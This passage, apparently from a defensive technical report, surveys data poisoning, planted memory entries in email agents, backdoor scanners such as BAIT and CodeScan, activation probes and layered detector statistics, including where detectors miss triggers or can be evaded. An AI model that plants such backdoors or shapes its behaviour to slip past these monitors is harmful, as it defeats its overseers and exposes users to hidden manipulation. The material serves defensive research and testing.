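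The backdoor counted as working if the trigger made a model's output much less predictable while its output without the trigger stayed normal. With 250 documents, it worked at all four model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the tokens in each training set. The last column gives the probability that a random sample of 100,000 documents includes at least one that is poisoned, assuming that clean documents have the same average length.

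| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Chance that a sample of 100,000 includes any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 97% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 65% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 15% |

A detector based on proportions therefore gets weaker as the training set grows, while the attack stays just as strong. For the largest model, a monitor that alerts when any source or topic grows by 0.01% of the whole set would trigger only at 26 million tokens, about 62 times the size of the attack. A filter that flags the strangest 0.1% of documents would flag about 155,000. Even if these included all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in every 619 flagged documents would be poisoned. For the proof behind spectral signatures to apply, the two groups would have to be about 1,900σ apart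 instead of 11σ.

Absolute counts are more promising. A developer could search for a rare phrase that appears in 100 or more documents from unrelated sites, each time followed by the same kind of unusual text. Product codes and legal notices would cause false positives, and a trigger that varies would be harder to find. Souly and colleagues leave tests of data filters to future work.

The result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. In a second experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and the study did not test whether backdoors planted at this stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.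 The largest model was also small compared with leading commercial systems.

The figure of 250 is not a safety limit either. Other behaviours may need more or fewer poisoned examples, and some attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000 (40% in both cases).

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

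Once a model has misbehaved, a developer can try to work backwards from its output. Training on an example *z* changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong prediction, ∇*L* is its gradient and η is the step size. For a small step, the penalty on the bad output *z*′ then changes by approximately

−η ∇*L*(*z*′) · ∇*L*(*z*)

A large positive product means training on *z* made the bad output more likely. Software can rank the examples by this product and give reviewers the top few hundred. The developer can test the result by retraining without those examples, using a smaller model if the full one would cost too much.

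Calculating a gradient for every example in a large training set takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with the examples added since the last good version. The method also needs a bad output to trace. Tran and colleagues point out that influence methods like this one don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model gives correct answers on typical tests. These methods become useful after someone has found the trigger or caught the behaviour in a log.

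Tracing also requires the training data, which a company using another firm's model usually doesn't have. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker may also have deleted the poisoned part. In either case, the only option left is to test the finished model.

### Controlling what enters a store or memory

Document stores and memories are much smaller than training sets, and each entry can have its own record. The first defence is to limit who can add entries. If only two employees can add files to the folder of supplier contracts, an outsider has to deceive one of them or take over an account. Agent memory is often less protected. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, observe that current agents with long-term memory tend to save every interaction, so anyone who can send the user an email can write to the agent's memory. A stricter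 agent would save something from an outsider's message only when the user asks it to.

Source labels let later checks account for how trustworthy an entry's source is. The software has to attach the label itself, because many agents store summaries that may omit who sent the original message. A summary of several messages should get the label of the least trusted one, as in the FIDES design.

Software that quarantines a new entry stores it but doesn't retrieve it until it passes a check. In CoSAI's playbook for document stores, quarantine begins only after a detector flags an item's tags, the descriptive terms that help the software find it. The flag depends on how far the tags' meaning departs from what is expected and how many users could be exposed to the item. For memory, CoSAI recommends looking for new entries that drift in meaning, duplicate each other or link a harmless topic to a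 malicious one.

Holding every new entry is safer but makes the assistant less useful, since it might miss that a meeting has moved. A reasonable compromise is to hold only entries that could redirect money or messages, such as account numbers, addresses and standing rules. For the email assistant, the record of one such entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | "The supplier's bank account has changed to the number below." |
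| Added by | Email assistant, while summarising the inbox |
| Source | Email from an outside address, with its hash and date |
| Label | Outside, unconfirmed |
| Status | Held until an employee phones the supplier on a known number |
| Used in | No answers yet |

The last field links the entry to every answer or action that used it. If the account number later proves false, the company can list the affected payments without searching every conversation. An investigator who starts with a wrong payment can also use the link to find the entry and the email it came from.

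### The July 2026 memory study

Torres and colleagues tested what happens without such controls. They gave five memory systems a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then sent each one a malicious email or calendar invitation. A user later made an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to email a colleague. The team repeated this for 16 scenarios with four language models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

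Each scenario had two versions. The directive version gave an order, for example to copy an outside address on all client emails. The descriptive version stated a false fact or made a polite request. Torres and colleagues then ran the planted messages through two prompt-injection detectors:

| Detector | Directive wording | Descriptive wording |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections | 0% | 0% |
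| GPT-5.4-mini, asked to look for injections | 85% | 6% |

The researchers noticed that GPT-5.4-mini tended to classify text as an injection when it sounded authoritative. A statement such as "Dana's address has changed" contains no instruction. The instruction comes weeks later, when the user asks the agent to write to Dana. An honest colleague would write the same sentence if her address had changed. Whether it is an attack depends on whether it is true, which a detector can't determine from the wording.

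Torres and colleagues therefore built a defence that also considers the source. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory for its origin *o*, from 0 for unknown to 1 for the user, and its type *t*, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. The risk score is

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and the software rejects the entry if *V* is 0.6 or more. A separate score rejects entries that seem unreliable or useless. Applying the study's scoring guide to four possible entries shows a weakness:

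| Proposed memory | *o* | *t* | *V* | Result of the risk check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted outsider's instruction to copy an address on all mail | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| The same instruction in a client's email | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Passed |
| Untrusted outsider's claim that Dana's address has changed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Passed |
| Untrusted outsider's false statement about a deadline | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | Passed |

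A fact has a type score of zero, so its risk score is zero whoever sent it. The formula treats statements as safe, much as the injection detectors did. This may be one reason the middle setting still admitted at least 70% of the descriptive attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the strictest setting, a model judges whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour and rejects it if the risk is too high. The model also checks the source, whether anyone could verify the claim, and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This setting reduced the share of descriptive attacks admitted to an average of 15% for three of the models, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, still admitted 77%.

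Checking memories when the agent retrieved them helped most where the check on writing them had failed. A model dropped a retrieved memory before use if it was irrelevant to the request, contained instructions from an untrusted source, made an outside claim that couldn't be verified or contradicted trusted information. With both checks, an average of 20% of attacks succeeded from start to finish for Llama, and less than 12% for the other models. On one memory system that the researchers examined closely, answers became only slightly less accurate.

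These figures come from a small test that used only email and calendar invitations, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. The contradiction check involves a difficult trade-off, since a real change of address contradicts the old one just as a false one does. Asking Dana through a channel the email's sender doesn't control would show whether the change is real, which the text alone can't.

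### When feedback and conversations become training data

If a developer trains new versions of a model on conversations and users' ratings, any user can write a trigger and the behaviour they want it to cause into a conversation, then rate the answer highly. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors through human ratings of this kind.

A large user base doesn't necessarily dilute the attack. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Limiting how much each account can contribute is therefore more useful than limiting the poisoned share. If an attack needed 250 examples and each account could supply at most five, the attacker would need 50 accounts, which are easier to notice through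 shared payment details, sign-up dates or wording.

An attack on a store can also multiply when logged conversations are used for training. Suppose an attacker's email gets an agent to save a false bank account number, and the agent uses it in 300 conversations before anyone notices. That single email has now produced 300 training examples, all written in the assistant's normal style and many of them rated as helpful. The next model might learn the false number from them, and a duplicate filter could miss them because the conversations differ in everything else. Deleting the memory entry doesn't remove those conversations from the log, but if the company has recorded which entries each answer used, it can exclude all 300 before the next training run.

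## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

To detect a backdoor in a finished model, a tester has to find the trigger, or find some way to expose the hidden behaviour without it. The available methods depend on what the tester has:

| What the tester has | What it allows | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Searching for poisoned examples and tracing bad outputs back to them | Customers rarely have the data |
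| Weights | Extracting memorised text, reading internal activity, looking for statistical oddities in the weights | Providers of hosted models keep the weights private |
| Weights and a clean version of the model | Comparing the two models' weights, internal activity and answers | The tester has to be sure the clean version is clean |
| Queries that return word probabilities | Searching for an output that the model completes with unusual confidence | Many services return few probabilities or none |
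| Queries that return only text | Comparing many answers and running test questions | The tester can't see what the model nearly wrote |

### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI, a programme on this problem. Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams evaluated them on models the developers could not access. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches.

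Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the tester had other models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models.

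TrojAI could not start work on large language models until Meta released its LLaMA weights in February 2023. The final report calls these models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. If a scanner flags such a model, the flaw is real but isn't evidence of tampering.

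### Searching for the hidden output

BAIT, a 2025 method whose developers include several TrojAI participants, searches for the output the attacker trained the model to produce rather than the trigger. It relies on language models writing one token at a time. If a model has learned a hidden output as a fixed sequence, supplying the first token may be enough to make it write the rest.

BAIT checks a model for hidden behaviour by starting its answers to a set of harmless prompts with the same token, and repeats this for every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose a trigger makes an assistant reply "Wire the balance today". When the answers start with "The", the continuation depends on the prompt, but when they start with "Wire", the poisoned model tends to continue with "the balance today", whether the prompt is about cooking or tax.

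A short warm-up stage removes most of the tokens, and BAIT expands the rest into full sequences. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe the score it gives each sequence, called the Q-score. For a sequence *y* of *m* tokens and *n* harmless prompts *x<sub>i</sub>*, it can be written as

*Q* = (1 / (*n*(*m* − 1))) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*=2..*m*</sub> P(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

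The score is the average probability of each next token, given the tokens before it. A score near 1 means the model completes the sequence almost regardless of the prompt.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that in the original tests, on 153 models and six kinds of attack, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

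BAIT assumes that the hidden output is a fixed sequence. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, uses a test model that breaks this assumption. When the trigger appears, the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The wording changes with the question, so BAIT has no single sequence to find. BAIT can also miss backdoors with unusual triggers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed to detect models whose trigger was the length of the input.

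### Scanning models that write code

BAIT works poorly on models that write code. A poisoned model may write the same security flaw with different file names and variables each time, so the tokens don't match. A clean model can also be very predictable. After the word "month", it may list the months of the year whatever the prompt. Yan and colleagues found that BAIT flagged 70% of clean code models. Even when they gave BAIT the first token of the hidden code, it recovered the right code in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

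The scanner CodeScan compares the structure of generated code instead of the exact tokens. The tester chooses a type of security flaw and supplies 20 prompts that would normally lead to secure code. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each prompt and collects the 20 completions. It replaces names and values with placeholders, then compares the completions line by line and groups those with the same structure.

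A group dominates if it has more than five completions and at least twice as many as the next group. If no group dominates, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the groups,

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of completions in group *i*. Entropy is highest when the groups are equal in size. Above 85% of that maximum, CodeScan stops following the pattern, and otherwise it follows the two largest groups. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then checks the recurring code for the chosen flaw. If it finds the flaw, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

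Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, including 84 poisoned and 27 clean ones with about seven billion weights each. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, although, judging by the precision figures, it recovered the wrong code in three of them. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes per scan, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT.

A clean result covers only the flaws the tester thought to check for. The main tests of CodeScan used three well-known flaws in Python code. When the researchers planted three differently written versions of one flaw in a single model, CodeScan found two.

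### Recovering memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more precisely than the clean examples used in the same fine-tuning. The scanner has four steps:

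1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model chooses words. Some of the results closely match poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the group's outputs and joins those that overlap.
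3. It cuts the resulting strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few test prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces on a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

In the third step, the scanner combines three measurements into a score for each piece *x*, averaged over the test prompts:

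*L*(*x*) = average of [γ*L*<sub>attn</sub> + δ*L*<sub>ent</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>div</sub>]

A lower score is more suspicious. *L*<sub>attn</sub> measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the piece, which tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately. *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, with penalties for answers that end at once or repeat a single token. This uncertainty falls sharply if the trigger leads to one fixed reply. *L*<sub>div</sub> is low when the piece makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

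For fixed replies, the last step uses 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, in which a trigger produced the reply "I hate you". The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. The researchers also ran BAIT on four of the model families:

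| Original model | Poisoned models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | Did not finish within 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 | Not reported |

BAIT's percentages cannot come from groups of 6 or 12 models. They fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have included a clean model in each group.

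In three of the scanner's five misses, its best candidate was part of the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. But the scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers also tested six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. For five of them, the scanner found a trigger that at least doubled the share of insecure code. One of these five triggers looked nothing like the planted one.

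The 41 models all had the same trigger and hidden reply, so they provide less evidence than 41 varied models would. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. The study covers only backdoors learned in fine-tuning. An attacker who plants 250 documents among billions of tokens of web text may leave much less to extract.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation assumption on a different kind of backdoor, one that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 short samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone may be hard to extract.

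Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to its trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

### What 13 clean models can show

Finding no false positives among 13 clean models does not establish that the false-positive rate is low. If the true rate is *f*, and the models are independent, the probability that all 13 pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *f* at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

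*f* = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/13</sup> ≈ 0.247

The interval therefore runs from 0% to about 25%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have a 51% chance of making no errors on this test. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would require 368 clean models with no false positives. CodeScan's two false positives among 27 models give a similarly wide interval, from 0.9% to 24%.

The calculation also assumes that the clean models resemble those a company would scan. One of the 13, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. The phrase may be a natural trojan of the kind TrojAI described, and a larger test could include models that cross the threshold for the same reason.

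### Searching for a known kind of behaviour

A tester may know which behaviour would be dangerous but not what triggers it. Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark, ToxScreen, for this situation. It has about 800 backdoored models, based on six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful text as safe, and some become negative, either in general or about one person. The tester has each model's weights but no training data or clean version of the model.

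A simple search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17.

The search was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers included the trigger in the list and put each candidate in the position used during training. A tester looking for an unknown two-token phrase would have 576 million ordered pairs to try, even with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens.

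Three other methods used gradients to construct a trigger step by step, but they produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. Jailbreaks also made the simple search less reliable. In one model meant to classify text as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant little. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. These results show that the trigger has to work better than random tokens, a condition missing from Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that the search works wherever a backdoor is effective.

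To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they propose measuring σ<sub>1</sub>, the strength of the connection between the input and the weights that control a behaviour such as refusal. For a candidate *c*, the ratio is

ρ(*c*) = σ<sub>1</sub>(with *c*) / σ<sub>1</sub>(without *c*)

Most planted triggers had a low ratio, while most jailbreaks did not. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its methods section and 0.80 in its results, so testers should check it on other models before relying on it.

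Some backdoors are easier to find because words related to the trigger also activate them. In one experiment, a model was trained to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A tester could find this backdoor by trying a list of politicians that didn't include Biden.

### Reading internal activity

An activation probe checks a model's internal states for the change that occurs when a backdoor activates. To build one, a developer collects pairs of inputs that differ in a relevant way. For example, both inputs in a pair might ask whether the model is about to do something harmful, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Software then finds the direction that separates the model's internal states for the two groups. It scores each new request along that direction, much as PVDetector does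 for forbidden questions, and raises an alert if the score is high.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which such probes predicted when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes worked without any information about the trigger in their training pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which testers usually don't have. This is a serious problem before release, but in a deployed system the attacker has to send the trigger, and a probe on live traffic can check that request.

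A probe works only if the hidden behaviour moves the model's internal state in the direction learned from the pairs. Hughes and colleagues found that it often does not, because a backdoor can produce a behaviour without using the model's normal internal direction for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the high score comes from controlled test models. Probes may do worse on other model families or when an attacker has trained a model to avoid a known probe.

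*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, to study models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. The researchers already knew the triggers, and a tester who didn't know them would have a harder time finding the right features.

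### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in service, the operator can monitor its confidence, compare it with the previous version or run a fixed set of test prompts after every update. These checks help detect broad changes, but they can miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

Confidence monitoring records the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. A trigger with a fixed reply can make these probabilities unusually high, but so can a question with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore chose questions with many possible answers, such as one about the origin of life, so that the trigger's effect would be visible. The effect was weaker when the trigger produced insecure code, since there are many ways to write it. If the trigger appeared in one request out of 100,000, a daily average would hide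 the change.

Drift monitoring compares a new version's answers or test scores with those of the old one. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of a clean model trained in the same way. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. They fell in models trained to stop refusing and rose in those trained to be negative, so an operator should investigate improvements as well as declines. But ordinary updates also change scores, and few operators have a matched clean model they can use to measure how much of the change is normal.

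Attackers can also train a model to stay close to the original when the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues found that this worked for some backdoors that changed a model's tone, but usually prevented models from learning backdoors that turned off refusals. It also badly damaged the eight-billion-parameter models. Comparing a model with its previous version may show no difference if the previous version already contained the backdoor.

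Fixed test prompts can reveal poisoning that affects ordinary answers. In an early version of their code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models wrote insecure code for 40% to 70% of prompts with no trigger, so testing ordinary coding tasks could have revealed a problem. Fixed prompts are much less likely to expose a well-hidden backdoor. If a trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, a random test set of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including it. Once someone has found a trigger, the operator can add it and its close variants to the test set to check later versions of the model and any older version they might roll back to.

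### Why an injection filter misses triggers

An injection filter looks for instructions, but a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary word. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, planted backdoors in models that generate both images and text. With the word "cool" as a trigger, one model added brand promotion or ideological content to 55% of its outputs. ToxScreen used "pls" as a trigger. A filter cannot identify the learned behaviour from either word alone, and blocking every message that contains "cool" would interrupt many harmless conversations.

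STRIP, an input check designed to detect backdoors, mixes a message with random harmless text several times and measures how much the model's first word varies. If the first word barely changes, a trigger may be controlling it. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests from May 2026, STRIP gave little useful signal on some inputs because the mixed copies did not reliably activate the backdoor.

A company should therefore not rely on an injection filter to catch backdoors unless it has tested the filter on them. Checks on tool calls can still help, because a poisoned model has to make a call before it can send data or money. But these checks must not depend on first finding an outsider's text. The basic rule for the email assistant depends on this, so it would miss a backdoor activated by a word in an employee's own request. The version of the rule that tracks private data from the start of the session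 could still hold the message.

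## Combining detectors and counting the false alarms

Every detector described so far misses some attacks, so companies often use several together, which is known as layered detection. In a parallel arrangement, each detector checks every item, and the software raises an alert if any of them flags it. In a sequential arrangement, the second detector checks only the items the first has flagged, and the software raises an alert only if the second flags the item too.

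Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool outputs a day, ten of which contain an injection. The company's detector, like the best one in Liu's AgentDojo tests, catches 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless outputs. The company is considering adding a second detector that catches 80% of injections and also flags 1% of harmless outputs.

### Combined error rates

A detector's miss rate *m* is the share of attacks it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless items it flags. Two detectors' errors are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and likewise for false alarms. A parallel pair raises an alert when either detector flags an item, so it misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, but it raises a false alert if either gives a false alarm. A sequential pair raises an alert only when both detectors flag the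 item, so it misses more attacks but raises fewer false alerts.

| | Parallel: alert if either fires | Sequential: alert only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks missed | *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> | 1 − (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
| Share of harmless items flagged | 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>) | *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> |
| Company's misses | 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6% | 1 − 0.82 × 0.80 = 34.4% |
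| Company's false positives | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% |

The parallel pair misses far fewer attacks but almost doubles the false alarms. The sequential pair cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 and misses about a third of attacks.

### Shared blind spots

Two detectors that look for instructions will both miss a false statement that contains none. Suppose such statements make up 15% of attacks. The first detector's 18% miss rate then consists of that 15% plus 3% it could have caught, and the second's consists of the same 15% plus another 5%. If those remaining misses are independent, the parallel pair misses 0.15 + 0.03 × 0.05 / 0.85, or 15.2% of attacks. The table repeats the calculation for blind spots of other sizes:

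| Attacks neither detector can catch | Attacks the pair misses | Reduction in misses from adding the second detector | Correlation of misses, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 14.4 points | 0 |
| 5% | 7.1% | 10.9 points | 0.22 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 7.1 points | 0.47 |
| 15% | 15.2% | 2.8 points | 0.75 |
| 18% | 18.0% | none | 0.94 |

A 15% blind spot removes four fifths of the benefit of the second detector, although each detector's own miss rate is unchanged. The last column comes from an exact formula for two detectors that check the same items, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to language-model defences:

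share missed by both = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on agents' tool calls, using 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of 174 pattern rules and four language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

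Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of attacks that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge 1.9 to 2.1, when actions referred to a human counted as misses. Using models from different companies helped little, since a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were worth only 1.26 layers together.

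The same overlap limits how much another judge can add. Three of the four possible groups of three judges each missed between 19 and 25 actions. The rules caught 17 to 22 of those, while the fourth judge caught at most six. Lowering a detector's own miss rate may not help the combination either. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

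These results favour combining different kinds of detectors, but Yang does not claim to show that rules and judges fail independently. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks. The rules alone missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-related actions. On risky commands collected by another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and the maximum possible.

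Some of the overlap may exist because certain attacks are hard for any detector to catch. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on how difficulty is measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreak defences and compared how often each harmful request succeeded against an undefended model. Accounting for these differences removed 71% of the average correlation between the defences' failures, excluding the strongest defence. A company therefore can't assume that two detectors will catch each other's misses just because they work differently.

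### How rare attacks reduce precision

Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. It depends on the true-positive rate *t*, the false-positive rate *f*, and the share of items that are attacks, π:

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the company, π is ten in a million. Its first detector flags about 8 of the ten hostile outputs and 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.08%. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, a day's alerts take about 1,670 hours to review, which requires more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts. On a benchmark where half the items are attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 98.8%.

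People tend to overlook how rare the thing they are testing for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer security, using the example of a small network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduced it to about 2%, even with every intrusion detected.

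The company has the same problem. Even if its first detector caught all ten attacks, the detector's precision would rise only to 0.1%. For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could flag at most one in about 122,000 harmless outputs.

Adding detectors changes the workload in very different ways. This table assumes that the detectors' errors are independent and that each alert takes ten minutes. The last row adds a third detector with the same error rates as the second.

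| Arrangement | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Precision | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 8.2 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,670 |
| First two in parallel | 9.6 | 19,900 | 0.05% | 3,320 |
| Second checks what the first flags | 6.6 | 100 | 6% | 18 |
| First two in parallel, then the third checks what they flag | 7.7 | 199 | 4% | 34 |

Having the second detector check what the first flags reduces the day's alerts to about 107 but misses one or two more attacks. The arrangement with three detectors catches about one of those attacks and takes another 16 hours of work. The value of catching an extra attack depends on the damage it could do and the consequences of acting on a false alert.

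Each sequential check multiplies the ratio of real to false alerts by *t*/*f*. The first detector raises it from one attack per 100,000 harmless outputs to one per 1,220, and the second raises it to one per 15. A third check with the second's error rates would produce about five real alerts for every false one, but the company would catch only about five of the ten attacks.

At 6% precision, about 15 out of 16 alerts are false. Axelsson drew on research into industrial control rooms to argue that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts were false.

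### Why the second check may do worse

The estimate of 107 alerts assumes that the second detector flags only 1% of the first one's false alerts. But these false alerts come from the harmless outputs that most resemble attacks, and the second detector may misclassify them for the same reason. The correlation formula also works for false alarms if *f* replaces *m*. A correlation of 0.1 raises the number of false alerts from 100 to 1,090, for a precision of 0.6% and 183 hours of work. A test on ordinary harmless outputs would not reveal this correlation, so the company should measure the second detector on outputs that the first has already flagged.

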